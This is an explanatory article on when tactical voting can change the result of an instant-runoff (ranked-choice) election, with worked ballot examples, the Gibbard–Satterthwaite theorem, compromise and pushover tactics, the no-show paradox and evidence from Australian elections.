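# When tactical voting can change the result of an instant-runoff election, and why it is rarely worth trying

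## How an instant-runoff count works and what counts as tactical voting

Instant-runoff voting (IRV) elects one winner from several candidates. Each voter ranks the candidates in order of preference. In every round, the candidate with the fewest votes is eliminated and those ballots pass to the next choice marked on them, until one candidate remains. Australia uses this method to elect its House of Representatives, and Ireland uses it to elect its president. Voters adopted it by referendum in Maine in 2016 and in Alaska in 2020. Americans usually call it ranked-choice voting, Australians preferential voting, and the British the alternative vote.

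Under IRV, a voter can usually rank a minor candidate first safely, because the ballot moves to a major candidate once the minor one is eliminated. Supporters often recommend IRV for this reason. Sometimes, however, a group of voters would have done better by submitting a ranking that did not match its real preferences.

### Counting 100 ballots

The example below has three candidates, A, B and C, and 100 voters. The mathematician Douglas Woodall gave its figures as percentages in *Properties of Preferential Election Rules* (1994) to show how the result under IRV can differ from the result under other methods.

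| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A | B | C |
| 25 | B | A | C |
| 15 | C | A | B |
| 30 | C | B | A |

A candidate's first-preference score is the number of ballots that rank that candidate highest among those still in the count. In the first round C has 45, A has 30 and B has 25, so B, with the fewest, is eliminated. All 25 of B's voters put A second, so their ballots pass to A. A then wins the second round by 55 to 45, although C led the first.

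Many official rules stop the count as soon as a candidate has a majority. Researchers tend to continue eliminating candidates until only one remains. *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (de Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau, 2026) defines the count this way, with a tie-breaking rule fixed in advance. The winner is the same either way, since a candidate with more than half the votes cannot come last in any later round.

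The count never uses the second choices of C's 45 voters, because C reaches the final round. Thirty of those voters prefer B to A, but that preference has no effect on the result.

The same ballots can also be used for pairwise contests, which compare two candidates by counting how many voters rank each above the other, as if nobody else were standing. B beats A by 55 to 45, with support from the 25 voters who put B first and the 30 who rank C first, B second and A third. B also beats C by 55 to 45. A candidate who wins every pairwise contest is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French thinker the Marquis de Condorcet. Here B is the Condorcet winner, but is eliminated first in the instant-runoff count.

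Some elections have no Condorcet winner. If a third of the voters rank the candidates A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. When there is a Condorcet winner but IRV elects someone else, most voters who rank one of the two above the other prefer the Condorcet winner, and there are enough of them to change the result by voting differently.

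### Sincere ballots, tactical ballots and coalitions

A sincere ballot ranks the candidates in the voter's real order of preference. A tactical ballot departs from that order in the hope of a better result. The sincere winner is the candidate who wins when everybody votes sincerely, which is A in the example. Nobody can tell a tactical ballot from a sincere one by looking at it, because the difference depends on the voter's real preferences.

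Most of the research literature calls tactical voting "manipulation." In *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, Conitzer and Walsh use the word purely as a technical term and acknowledge that some people will see nothing manipulative about voting tactically.

An election is open to coalitional manipulation when a coalition, a group of voters who all prefer some other candidate to the one who wins under sincere voting, can elect that candidate by changing their ballots. In the formal test used by de Panafieu and colleagues, the altered ballots must produce a different winner from the sincere ones, and every voter whose ballot has changed must prefer the new winner to the old one. This excludes voters who change their ballots for a bribe or to help others without preferring the new winner themselves. Not everyone who prefers the new winner has to change their ballot.

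In the example, 55 voters prefer B to A. Of these, 25 already rank B first, so they have nothing to change. The other 30 rank C first, B second and A third. If six of them move B to the top, B has 31 first preferences, A has 30 and C has 39. A is then eliminated, A's ballots transfer to B, and B beats C by 61 to 39. If only five switched, A and B would tie at 30, and the tie-breaking rule would decide which of them was eliminated.

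### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem establishes

One might hope to design a voting rule under which no voter ever has a reason to do this. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975, that no acceptable one exists. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, confirmed an existing conjecture for all significant systems in which chance plays no role. In the version that Conitzer and Walsh give, the rule must pick a single winner from three or more candidates, and voters may hold any order of preference whatever. Any such rule has at least one of these defects:

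- it has a dictator, a fixed voter whose favourite always wins;
- it shuts out some candidate, who cannot win whatever the ballots say;
- in some situation, a voter gets a better result by misreporting his or her preferences.

Public elections cannot tolerate a dictator or a candidate barred from winning in advance, which leaves the last defect.

The theorem applies only when there are at least three candidates and voters are free to hold any order of preference. With two candidates, nobody gains by voting falsely under simple majority rule, because the only false ballot is a vote for the candidate one likes less. Preferences are restricted if all the candidates can be placed on a line from left to right and every voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. In that case, the voters can be ordered by their favourites and the middle voter's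 favourite elected, and nobody gains by misreporting. Conitzer and Walsh point out that nobody can make real preferences fit the line, and that throwing out ballots that do not fit it would just force people to misreport.

Adding chance to a voting rule doesn't help much either. Gibbard proved in 1977 that if a rule uses a lottery and no voter can gain by misreporting their preferences, it must be a random mixture of two poor kinds of rule, those in which at most one voter's ballot affects the outcome and those in which at most two candidates can win.

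IRV has no dictator, and any candidate can win, so the theorem applies to it. With a small change to the example, one voter can change the result. If A and B start with 28 first preferences each and C with 44, and the tie-breaking rule goes against B, then B is eliminated and A wins. A voter who ranked C, then B, then A could have broken the tie and elected B by ranking B first.

The theorem establishes only that at least one possible set of ballots is like this. A rule that is vulnerable in one election in a million fails in the same sense as one that is vulnerable in every election. The theorem does not establish how often the opportunity arises, or whether a voter who does not know the other ballots should try to use it. Durand (2025) stresses in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* that voting rules differ a great deal in how often they are vulnerable.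 IRV does well on this measure, despite several theoretical features that seem to encourage tactical voting.

### One voter or many

The theorem concerns a single voter, but most research on IRV concerns groups because real electorates are so large. In the original example, B trails A by five votes, so one voter switching does not change the result. With the same proportions and a million voters, B would trail by 50,000. One ballot can change the winner only if two candidates are within a vote of each other when one of them is eliminated, and the winner depends on which one is eliminated.

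De Panafieu and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Xia that extends this finding from one manipulator to any fixed number. If at most k of n voters may change their ballots, the probability that they can change the result falls roughly as k divided by the square root of n, so four times as many voters means about half the chance. This limit no longer applies if the group can grow with the electorate. In the million-voter version, 300,000 people rank C, then B, then A, and just over 50,000 of them would be enough to change the result. Durand therefore describes manipulation by coalitions as still significant in large elections, unlike manipulation by individuals.

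In *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (2013), Green-Armytage sorts earlier studies along this line and chooses to work on coalitions. For a given election, he tests whether any group of voters could replace the sincere winner with a candidate they all prefer. If no group can, sincere voting is what game theorists call a core equilibrium.

One objection to this measure is that tens of thousands of strangers do not coordinate their votes, and nothing would hold them to a plan if they tried. De Panafieu and colleagues accept much of this. They interpret the measure as one of regret, showing how often a population that voted sincerely would find afterwards that some of its members could have had a result they liked better. They do not treat it as a forecast of how exposed an election is to tactical voting. In the example, the 30 voters who preferred B to A would be in that position after the election.

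Regret is still a reason to care about tactical voting. Durand mentions the moral dilemma that tactical voting creates for voters and the advantage it gives those who use it over those who do not. Conitzer and Walsh add that the effort of working out tactics would be wasted even if everybody were equally good at it.

### Why burying a rival or leaving places blank does not help a favourite

Burying and truncation can help a favourite win under other voting rules, but not under IRV. Burying means ranking a strong rival lower than the voter's true preference, to help a candidate the voter likes more. Truncation means leaving the lower places on the ballot blank.

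Green-Armytage gives an example of burying. Of 100 voters, 49 rank the candidates Right, Centre-left, Left. Another 24 rank them Centre-left, Right, Left, and 24 more rank them Centre-left, Left, Right. The last three rank them Left, Centre-left, Right. The Borda count gives a candidate two points for each first place and one for each second, so Centre-left wins with 148 points to 122 for Right and 30 for Left. If the 49 supporters of Right instead rank Centre-left last, below Left, which they like even less, Centre-left falls to 99 points, Left rises to 79, and Right wins with its original 122.

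Under IRV this tactic does not change the result. Left drops out first with three votes, those ballots pass to Centre-left, and Centre-left beats Right by 51 to 49. The 49 ballots that rank Right first stay with Right through both rounds, so their lower rankings have no effect.

An IRV ballot counts for one candidate at a time, and it moves to a lower choice only after every candidate ranked above it has been eliminated. Adding a further choice to a ballot therefore cannot help or hurt any candidate already listed on it. Woodall (1997), in *Monotonicity of single-seat preferential election rules*, treats the absence of help and the absence of harm as separate properties, called later-no-help and later-no-harm.

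A voter's lower rankings do affect which of the other candidates wins once the voter's favourite is eliminated. In the example with A, B and C, the 25 voters who put B first might try to stop A by ranking C above A. B still drops out, and their ballots pass to C, the candidate they like least, who beats A by 70 to 30. If they rank only B, their ballots leave the count when B does, and C beats A by 45 to 30. Both are examples of a backfire, a tactical vote that leaves the voters who cast it worse off than sincere ballots would have.

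With four or more candidates, voters can occasionally get a better result by leaving later preferences blank, though this never helps their favourite win. Suppose that 10 of 100 voters rank W > X > Y > Z, 22 rank X > Y > Z > W, 28 rank Y > Z > X > W, and 40 put Z first. If the ten submit their full ranking, W is eliminated first and their votes move to X, which then has 32 votes to Y's 28. Y is eliminated next, and Z beats X by 68 to 32. If the ten list only W, W is still eliminated first, but X is eliminated next with 22 votes, and Y beats Z by 50 to 40. The ten therefore get their third choice instead of their last.

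Short ballots are still common. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) cites a median of 35 per cent of voters ranking only one candidate in American ranked-choice elections with three candidates and no strong majority candidate, and 34 per cent in those with four. Why voters do this is poorly understood. Some may have no opinion about the other candidates, and some may be following advice from their favourite. Voters who leave the other places blank to protect their favourite gain nothing.

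Because IRV gives voters this protection, it cannot always elect the Condorcet winner. Woodall proved that no rule which always does so can have either property, and part of the proof uses just 15 ballots. Three voters list only A, three only B and three only C. Two more rank A, C, B, two rank B, A, C and two rank C, B, A. The three candidates' positions are exactly symmetrical, so any rule that does not leave them tied after the slightest change in the ballots must then elect one of them, say A. Now let the three voters who listed only A add B second and C third. B beats A by 7 to 5 and C by 8 to 7, so B becomes the Condorcet winner and must be elected. A's supporters have defeated A by giving an honest second choice, so such a rule gives them a reason to withhold it, while IRV does not.

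A tactic that works under IRV therefore has to change which candidate a ballot counts for before the order of elimination is settled. The two main tactics are compromise and pushover voting. In a compromise vote, the voter ranks a more electable candidate above their favourite, as the six switchers did when they moved B above C. In a pushover vote, the voter ranks a weak rival first, so that a stronger rival is eliminated and the voter's favourite faces the weak one in the last round.

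## Ranking a compromise candidate above a favourite

A compromise vote can save a candidate who would beat every rival one to one (a Condorcet winner) but has too few first preferences to survive the early rounds. Writers on voting call the loss of such a candidate a centre squeeze, which *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) defines as the elimination of a centrist Condorcet winner in the first round. Burlington's mayoral election of 2009 and Alaska's special election for Congress in August 2022 both failed to elect a Condorcet winner. Supporters of a losing rival can sometimes prevent this by ranking the centrist first. They gain if the centrist is their second choice and the candidate who would win under sincere voting is their last.

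### How the candidate a majority prefers comes last

In this example, 100 voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 on the left to 100 on the right, and each prefers candidates who stand closer to them. Candidate A stands at 28, C at 52 and B at 78. Voters up to 40 are nearest to A, those between 40 and 65 to C, and the rest to B. The voters' full rankings are as follows.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
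|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | C | B |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 13 | C | A | B |
| 12 | C | B | A |

C would beat A head to head by 60 to 40, because everyone to the right of 40 is closer to C than to A. C would also beat B by 65 to 35, because everyone to the left of 65 is closer to C than to B. But C has the fewest first preferences, with 25, and is eliminated. Of those ballots, 13 pass to A and 12 to B, and A wins by 53 to 47.

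C does badly because of where A and B stand. On this line, C's share is half the distance between A and B, wherever C stands between them. If A and B each moved ten points towards the middle, C's share would fall from 25 to 15, although C would still beat each of them one to one. The same pattern also occurs in models where voters and candidates differ on several issues at once.

A Condorcet winner who reaches the last round wins, since that round is a pairwise contest. According to *The Australian Vote* (2025), IRV always elects a Condorcet winner who has more than a third of the votes, either from the start or through transfers received before being eliminated. When three or more candidates remain, one with more than a third of the votes cannot be last, because the others would then each have more than a third as well. C has 25 votes out of 100, which is below that threshold.

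The squeeze goes against majority rule, so critics often treat it as a fatal flaw. How much it matters in practice depends partly on how many candidates people rank. Atkinson, Foley and Ganz simulated elections from American survey data, assuming that every voter ranks every candidate, and found that IRV's winners were much further from the middle voter than Condorcet winners were. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* extends their simulations to include incomplete ballots, and most of the difference disappears. C's majorities depend on other candidates' supporters, and C can lose them if those supporters rank only one candidate. If A's and B's voters listed only their favourites, the ballots would show C losing to A by 25 to 40 and to B by 25 to 35.

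### How six voters can change the result

B's 35 supporters get their last choice when A wins. Suppose six of them rank C first and B second. A still has 40 votes, but C now has 31 and B has 29, so B drops out. The 29 remaining B ballots pass to C, who beats A by 60 to 40. All 35 of B's supporters get their second choice, including the 29 who voted sincerely.

Six is the smallest number that is certain to work. Each switch takes a vote from B and gives one to C, so it closes the gap between them by two. If B has *b* first preferences, C has *c*, and *s* voters switch, C overtakes B when *c* + *s* is greater than *b* − *s*, or

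*s* > (*b* − *c*) / 2.

Here that is (35 − 25) / 2 = 5, so five switchers produce a tie and six break it.

| B supporters who rank C first | A | B | C | Who drops out first | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 35 | 25 | C | A beats B, 53 to 47 |
| 4 | 40 | 31 | 29 | C | A beats B, 53 to 47 |
| 5 | 40 | 30 | 30 | B or C, by tie-break | depends on the tie-break |
| 6 | 40 | 29 | 31 | B | C beats A, 60 to 40 |
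| 35 | 40 | 0 | 60 | B | C beats A, 60 to 40 |

If too few of B's supporters rank C first, C is still eliminated, their ballots go back to B, and B loses to A by the same six votes as before. Extra switchers do no harm, because B would have lost anyway and C beats A however many of B's supporters have moved.

The switch also has no effect on the contest between C and A, since everyone who switches already preferred C to A. So three things have to hold:

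- A would beat B in the last round, or B's supporters have nothing to gain.
- C would beat A one to one.
- More than half the gap between B and C, in voters, must move from B to C.

If C would lose to A, compromising neither helps nor harms B's supporters. Suppose 15 of B's 35 supporters had A as their second choice. A would beat C by 55 to 45, and would win with or without the switch.

C also has to beat A on the ballots that people actually submit. After six voters switch, C has 31 votes and needs more than 40, so at least ten of the 29 voters who still rank B first must have listed C above A. If all 29 stopped at B, their ballots would leave the count and A would beat C by 40 to 31. The six would have gained nothing by switching, though A would have won without the switch too.

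Sometimes the voters who need to compromise support the candidate in the lead. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* contains an example with 480 voters in which the leader has 180 first preferences, the runner-up 170 and the Condorcet winner 130. The Condorcet winner drops out, and the runner-up then beats the leader by 240 to 230. The leader's supporters include 130 who rank the Condorcet winner second and the runner-up last. If 26 of them rank the Condorcet winner first instead, just over half the 50-vote gap between that candidate and the leader, the leader drops out and the Condorcet winner beats the runner-up by 260 to 190. People whose candidate is ahead on first preferences are unlikely to think of doing this.

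### When too many switchers spoil the compromise

Ranking a compromise candidate first can also elect someone who is not the Condorcet winner, but in that case the tactic fails if too many voters switch. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, describe such a case, the 2008 election for county executive in Pierce County, Washington. With three candidates left, Bunney had 118,690 votes, McCarthy 92,208 and Goings 77,417. Goings was eliminated, and McCarthy beat Bunney.

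Some of Bunney's supporters preferred Goings to McCarthy. Goings would have lost a last round against McCarthy, so these voters could have elected Goings only if enough of them switched their first choice to Goings for McCarthy to come third, behind both Goings and Bunney. Goings would then have beaten Bunney in the last round. This required between 14,792 and 26,481 voters to switch. If more had switched, Bunney would have been eliminated and McCarthy would still have won.

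About 27,700 voters ranked Bunney first and Goings second, and the plan would have failed if all of them had followed it. The election is therefore not open to compromise under Green-Armytage's definition, which requires the plan to work when everybody who prefers the challenger to the winner ranks the challenger first. It is open to compromise under Graham-Squire and McCune's definition, which requires only that some group of those voters could have succeeded.

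### When a compromise backfires

The result changes if 16 of C's 25 supporters in the 100-voter example put B second and nine put A second, instead of 12 and 13. If all other rankings stay the same and everybody votes sincerely, C still drops out, but B beats A by 51 to 49.

If the same six B supporters rank C first, the first-preference count is again 40 for A, 31 for C and 29 for B. B is eliminated and C beats A by 60 to 40. The six have caused their favourite to lose to their second choice, which also hurts the 29 B supporters who still ranked B first.

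The election in which the compromise works and the one in which it backfires differ by four ballots out of 100, all cast by C's supporters. The first-preference scores are 40, 35 and 25 in both, so B's supporters could not tell from a poll of first choices which election they were in. If 14 or fewer of C's voters put B second, B loses the last round and the compromise works. If 16 or more do, B wins the last round and the compromise backfires.

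A worse backfire is possible when the compromise candidate would have won anyway. Suppose C has 35 first preferences, B has 34 and A has 31, and all of A's voters put C second. A is eliminated and C beats B by 66 to 34. Four of B's supporters rank the candidates B, C, A, and the other 30 rank them B, A, C. If those four put C first to stop A, the first-preference totals become C 39, A 31 and B 30. B is now eliminated, the 30 remaining ballots pass to A, and A, the four voters' last choice, beats C by 61 to 39.

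This is a monotonicity failure, in which ranking a candidate higher makes that candidate lose. It happened here because C could beat B but not A, so C needed B to stay in the count. With three candidates, a compromise vote can make the result worse for the voter only if the favourite or the compromise candidate would have won under sincere voting. Otherwise, the voter's last choice was already going to win.

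### The no-show paradox

Some of B's supporters in the original example could also have elected C by staying at home. If 11 of the 35 had not voted, B would have had 24 votes to C's 25 and A's 40. B would have been eliminated, and C would have beaten A by 49 to 40. By voting sincerely, the 11 got their last choice instead of their second.

This is the no-show paradox, which Felsenthal (2010), in *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures*, defines as a case in which a voter does better by not taking part than by voting sincerely. He treats it as an extreme version of the truncation paradox, in which a voter does better by listing only part of their true ranking. In an election with many voters, it usually takes a group to produce either paradox. In Alaska's special election, for example, 5,400 of the voters who ranked Sarah Palin first and Nick Begich second could have elected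 Begich by abstaining.

Abstaining can also elect C by getting B eliminated first, but it takes more voters than compromise voting. An abstention takes a vote from B without giving one to C, so it closes the gap between them by one vote instead of two, and the tactic needs 11 of B's supporters instead of six. Too many abstentions elect A, because C loses those votes in the last round. With 19 abstentions C still beats A by 41 to 40, with 20 they tie, and with more than 20 A wins. Any group that could elect C by abstaining could also do it by ranking C first, which would give C a bigger majority. The paradox is therefore more useful as a criticism of IRV than as advice to voters.

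The paradox also needs the squeezed candidate to have some support of their own. McCune and Wilson (2024), in *The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections*, cite a minimum of one-sixth of first preferences. The reasoning is short if *a*, *b* and *c* stand for the three candidates' shares:

1. To eliminate B, abstentions must bring B's vote below *c*. C can then gain less than *c* from the B ballots that remain, so C can beat A only if *a* is less than 2*c*.
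2. A beat B when everybody voted, with at most all of C's ballots to help. So *b* is less than *a* + *c*, which is less than 3*c*.
3. The three shares therefore add up to less than 6*c*, and *c* must be more than a sixth.

A compromise candidate doesn't need a minimum number of first-choice votes for the tactic to work. Suppose A has 49 first-choice votes, B has 49 and C has two. B's supporters all rank C second, and C's rank A second. If everyone votes sincerely, C is eliminated and A beats B by 51 to 49. If 24 of B's supporters rank C first instead, A has 49 votes, C has 26 and B has 25, so B is eliminated and C beats A by 51 to 49.

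McCune and Wilson study the reverse case, the negative participation paradox, in which extra voters cause the candidate they rank last to win. In the 2023 election for Ward 8 of Minneapolis City Council, the last three candidates were Stevenson with 3,640 votes, Jenkins with 3,591 and White with 668, and Jenkins won. If another 3,000 people had voted for White, with Jenkins second and Stevenson last, White would have had 3,668 votes, Jenkins would have been eliminated, and Stevenson would have beaten White by 5,070 to 4,680.

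The calculation is correct, but it is a weak criticism of that election because McCune and Wilson themselves say that these 3,000 voters probably do not exist. The no-show paradox concerns people who did vote, so it is better evidence of how IRV treated a real electorate.

### How much "lesser evil" voting IRV removes

Under plurality voting, each voter marks one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. Supporters of a minor candidate therefore have a strong reason to vote for the "lesser evil" of the two main ones. In Green-Armytage's example, 49 voters favour Right, 48 favour Centre-left and three favour Left. Right wins if everyone votes for their favourite, but Centre-left wins if Left's three supporters vote for it instead.

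*A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) presents IRV as a solution to this problem. IRV works in this example because Left's three ballots pass to Centre-left, who wins without anybody voting tactically.

Some reformers go further and claim that IRV solves the lesser-evil problem altogether. Alex Small reports and rejects this claim in *Geometric construction of voting methods that protect voters' first choices* (2010). He uses the favourite betrayal criterion, which a voting rule passes if no voter ever has to rank another candidate above their favourite to get a better result. IRV fails because, if all 35 of B's supporters rank B first, A wins whatever they put underneath. Approval voting, in which voters may support as many candidates as they like, passes.

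Voters can safely rank their favourite first while that candidate is weak. In Green-Armytage's example, Left can gain many votes before this becomes unsafe. Of Centre-left's 48 supporters, 24 put Left second and 24 put Right second. If 22 of those who put Left second come to prefer Left and rank it first, Left has 25 votes and Centre-left has 26. Left is eliminated and Centre-left still wins. If one more voter does the same, Left has 26 votes and Centre-left has 25. Centre-left is eliminated, 24 of its ballots pass to Right, and Right beats Left by 73 to 27, so Left's 26 supporters have elected their last choice by ranking their favourite first.

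Supporters of a candidate with no chance of winning need to compromise under plurality, but can usually vote sincerely under IRV. The voters with a reason to compromise under IRV are instead those whose favourite is strong enough to eliminate the compromise candidate but too weak to win.

The problem also arises in fewer elections under IRV than under plurality. Green-Armytage states that if plurality is not open to compromise in a given election, IRV is not open to it either. He omits the proof, but it is short for three candidates if we ignore ties. Suppose P wins under plurality and no group could do better by compromising on X or Y. P must then have more first preferences than there are voters who prefer X to P, and more than there are who prefer Y to P. Otherwise one of those groups could rank its candidate first and defeat P. Everyone who does not rank P first is in at least one of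 the groups, so P has more than half as many first preferences as X and Y combined, and so more than a third of the total. P therefore reaches the final round, and wins it because P beats both X and Y one to one. P's opponents cannot prevent this by raising a candidate they already prefer to P.

Some elections are open to compromise under plurality but not under IRV, such as the one with 49 votes for Right and three for Left.

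Australian elections provide evidence that some voters still compromise. In recent federal elections, independents known as Teals have won seats from the centre-right Liberal Party. In a seat that Labor cannot win, a Labor supporter who wants to unseat the Liberal is in the same position as B's supporters, with the Liberal as A and the Teal as C. If Labor stays ahead of the Teal, the Teal is eliminated before Labor's ballots can transfer, so ranking the Teal second is not enough.

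David Solomon, a former political correspondent, looked for signs of this tactic in *What Labor's review reveals about tactical voting and the Teals*, published in Pearls and Irritations. He used figures from the Australian Labor Party's official *2025 Campaign Review* (2026). Labor's vote is normally higher in the House of Representatives than in the Senate, by about 2.5 to 5 percentage points over the previous eight elections. In 2025 its national House vote was half a point lower than its Senate vote. In 14 seats where Teals or other independents were in close contests, its House vote was almost 11 to 22.4 points lower, with an average gap of just over 16. Allowing for the usual difference, Solomon puts tactical voting by former Labor voters in those seats in the high teens.

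Surveys also provide evidence of tactical voting. The Australian Election Study's *The 2022 Australian Federal Election* describes most Teal voters that year as tactical Labor and Greens voters, and reports that fewer than one in five had previously voted for the Liberals or their National Party allies. Cameron, McAllister and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 Australian Federal Election* that about half of those who voted for an independent that year had voted Labor or Green in 2022, which they say suggests "a degree of tactical voting".

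Neither kind of evidence shows how people really ranked the candidates. A voter who honestly preferred the local independent but wanted Labor senators would widen the gap between Labor's House and Senate votes without voting tactically. A voter who moved from Labor to an independent between elections may have come to prefer the independent. Solomon's estimate is therefore better read as an upper limit on compromise voting in those seats. Even half of it could matter, because a shift of eight points from Labor to an independent changes the margin between them by 16.

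## Ranking a weak rival first to remove a strong one

Voters who cast a pushover vote rank a weak rival first to eliminate a strong one and help their favourite win. This differs from compromising, where voters give up on their favourite to stop somebody worse.

The following example again has 100 voters and three candidates, but the letters now stand for different candidates. A is the favourite of the voters who might use the tactic, C is the strong rival and B is the weak one.

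| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A | C | B |
| 21 | A | B | C |
| 19 | C | A | B |
| 12 | C | B | A |
| 22 | B | C | A |
| 6 | B | A | C |

A leads with 41 first preferences, C has 31 and B has 28. If everybody votes sincerely, B drops out, 22 of B's ballots pass to C and six to A, and C wins by 53 to 47. A would have beaten B in the last round by 60 to 40, because 19 of C's 31 supporters prefer A to B, so A's supporters need C to come last in the first round instead of B. C is only three votes ahead of B, and A is ten ahead of C, so a few of A's supporters can rank B first without putting A last.

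Suppose some of the 20 voters whose real order is A>C>B submit B>A>C instead:

1. B gains their votes and overtakes C.
2. C now has the fewest votes and drops out.
3. C's ballots pass on, 19 to A and 12 to B.
4. A beats B, although the switchers' own ballots count for B to the end.

The result depends on how many of them switch.

| A>C>B voters who rank B first | A | B | C | Who drops out first | Last round |
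|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 28 | 31 | B | C beats A, 53 to 47 |
| 3 | 38 | 31 | 31 | B or C, by tie-break | depends on the tie-break |
| 4 | 37 | 32 | 31 | C | A beats B, 56 to 44 |
| 9 | 32 | 37 | 31 | C | A beats B, 51 to 49 |
| 10 | 31 | 38 | 31 | A or C, by tie-break | B beats C, or A and B tie |
| 11 | 30 | 39 | 31 | A | B beats C, 60 to 40 |
| 20 | 21 | 48 | 31 | A | B beats C, 69 to 31 |

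A wins if four to nine voters switch. If 11 or more switch, A drops out and B wins, which is the worst result for those who switched. A compromise vote usually has no such upper limit.

### The window for switchers

Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the sincere first-preference scores and *x* the number of A's supporters who rank B first. After the switch, A has *a* − *x* votes, B has *b* + *x* and C still has *c*. For C to drop out, both of the others must be ahead:

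- *b* + *x* > *c*, so *x* must be more than *c* − *b*;
- *a* − *x* > *c*, so *x* must be less than *a* − *c*.

The window is therefore *c* − *b* < *x* < *a* − *c*. In the example that is 3 < *x* < 10.

A must also beat B in the last round, where the switchers' ballots count for B. On sincere ballots A leads B by 20 votes, 60 to 40. Each switch cuts that lead by two, so *x* must be less than 10. This is the same upper limit as before, but in other elections it can be lower, sometimes so low that no value of *x* works.

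In an election with two separate rounds of voting, supporters of A can vote for B in the first round and go back to A in the second. If nine of them did this, A would win 60 to 40, instead of 51 to 49 under IRV. FairVote's *Monotonicity and IRV*, a page by the American group that campaigns for IRV, uses this difference to argue that the tactic is a bigger problem in two-round elections. Its example is from 2008, when the radio host Rush Limbaugh urged conservative listeners to vote for Hillary Clinton in the Democratic primary after John McCain was already sure of the Republican nomination.

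The window can contain a value only if its lower end, *c* − *b*, is below its upper end, *a* − *c*, which means that 2*c* must be less than *a* + *b*. Since *a* + *b* counts everyone who does not rank C first, it equals *n* − *c*, where *n* is the whole electorate. So 3*c* must be less than *n*, and **the sincere winner must have less than a third of first preferences**. The window contains *n* − 3*c* − 1 whole numbers, which is 100 − 93 − 1 = 6 in the example, unless the A against B condition rules some out.

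A has no majority, or A would have won already, so B and C together have more than half of the first preferences. C has more than B, so C has more than a quarter. C also has less than a third, so B must have more than a sixth. *The Australian Vote* derives the same limits. The "weak" rival in a pushover is therefore a serious but beatable candidate. If a voter ranks a fringe candidate first instead, that candidate is eliminated and the ballot simply passes to the voter's next choice.

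### Which of the favourite's supporters take the risk

Overshooting hurts only some of A's supporters. The 20 who rank A>C>B would get B, their last choice, instead of C, the sincere winner and their second choice. The 21 who rank A>B>C can't get a worse result than they would by voting sincerely, because that already elects C, their last choice.

Suppose that 11 of those 21 rank B first and none of the A>C>B voters do. A drops out, as before, but the 20 A>C>B ballots pass to C, who beats B by 51 to 49, so the tactic fails. If two or more of the 11 are A>C>B voters, B wins, because their votes stay with B instead of passing to C.

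*The Australian Vote* has a larger example of the safe kind. With the letters changed to match the ones above, 2,000 voters rank A>B>C, 1,500 rank C>A>B and 1,300 rank B>C>A. If everyone votes sincerely, B drops out and C beats A by 2,800 to 2,000. If between 201 and 499 of A's supporters rank B first, C drops out and A wins. If more than 500 do it, A drops out and B wins, which A's supporters still prefer to C. So a group whose members all dislike the sincere winner most can misjudge the numbers without getting a worse result, as long as it is right that this candidate would have won.

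### Why the tactic depends on a monotonicity failure

Suppose a voting rule elects A when four voters whose favourite is A submit B>A>C. If they submit A>B>C instead, A moves up and B and C stay in the same order. Under a monotonic rule, a higher ranking never makes a candidate lose, so A still wins. These voters therefore don't need to rank a weak rival above their favourite, because A>B>C elects A whenever B>A>C would.

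Under IRV, voting A>B>C does not help these four voters. Their second and third choices are not counted while A is still in the race, so the first-round totals stay at 41 for A, 31 for C and 28 for B, and C wins. C is eliminated only if the four rank B first and A second, and A then wins.

Researchers call this a downward failure, because a candidate wins by being ranked lower on some ballots. In an upward failure, a winner loses by being ranked higher, as in the last section's example, where four voters raised the winner to first place and that candidate lost. Miller (2017), in *Closeness Matters*, points out that reversing either one produces the other. In the 100-voter election, A wins after the pushover tactic works. If the switchers then put A back on top, A loses, so those ballots show an upward failure.

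If the sincere ballots are open to a downward failure, some of the loser's supporters can elect their favourite by ranking it lower. Nobody can use an upward failure to elect their favourite. Some of the runner-up's supporters could defeat the winner by ranking the winner first, which would eliminate the runner-up and elect the third candidate. But about half as many of them could get the same result by ranking the third candidate first, which is an ordinary compromise vote.

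### The exact conditions with three candidates

Miller, a political scientist, gives necessary and sufficient conditions for elections in which everybody ranks all three candidates and there are enough voters that ties don't matter. As before, when everyone votes sincerely, B drops out first and C beats A.

An election is open to an upward failure, in which C would lose by being ranked higher, if and only if:

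- B has more than a quarter of the first preferences;
- B would beat C in a pairwise contest.

An election is open to a downward failure, in which A would win by being ranked lower, if and only if:

- C has less than a third of the first preferences;
- the number of voters who rank A>B>C is greater than *c* − *b*;
- the number who rank C>B>A is less than *n*/2 − *c*.

The 100-voter example passes all three downward tests. C has 31 first preferences, the 21 voters who rank A>B>C outnumber the three-vote gap between C and B, and the 12 who rank C>B>A are below the limit of 19. The example fails the upward test because B, with 28 first preferences, loses to C head to head by 51 to 49.

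The last downward condition ensures that A can still beat B after just enough people have switched. The middle condition comes from the strict definition of a downward failure, under which A can move down a ballot but B and C must stay in the same order. A voter who ranks A>B>C can therefore put B first, but one who ranks A>C>B cannot, because B would also have to move above C. Voters trying to win an election have no reason to follow this definition. *The Australian Vote* omits the middle condition, so its version covers any of A's supporters who switch.

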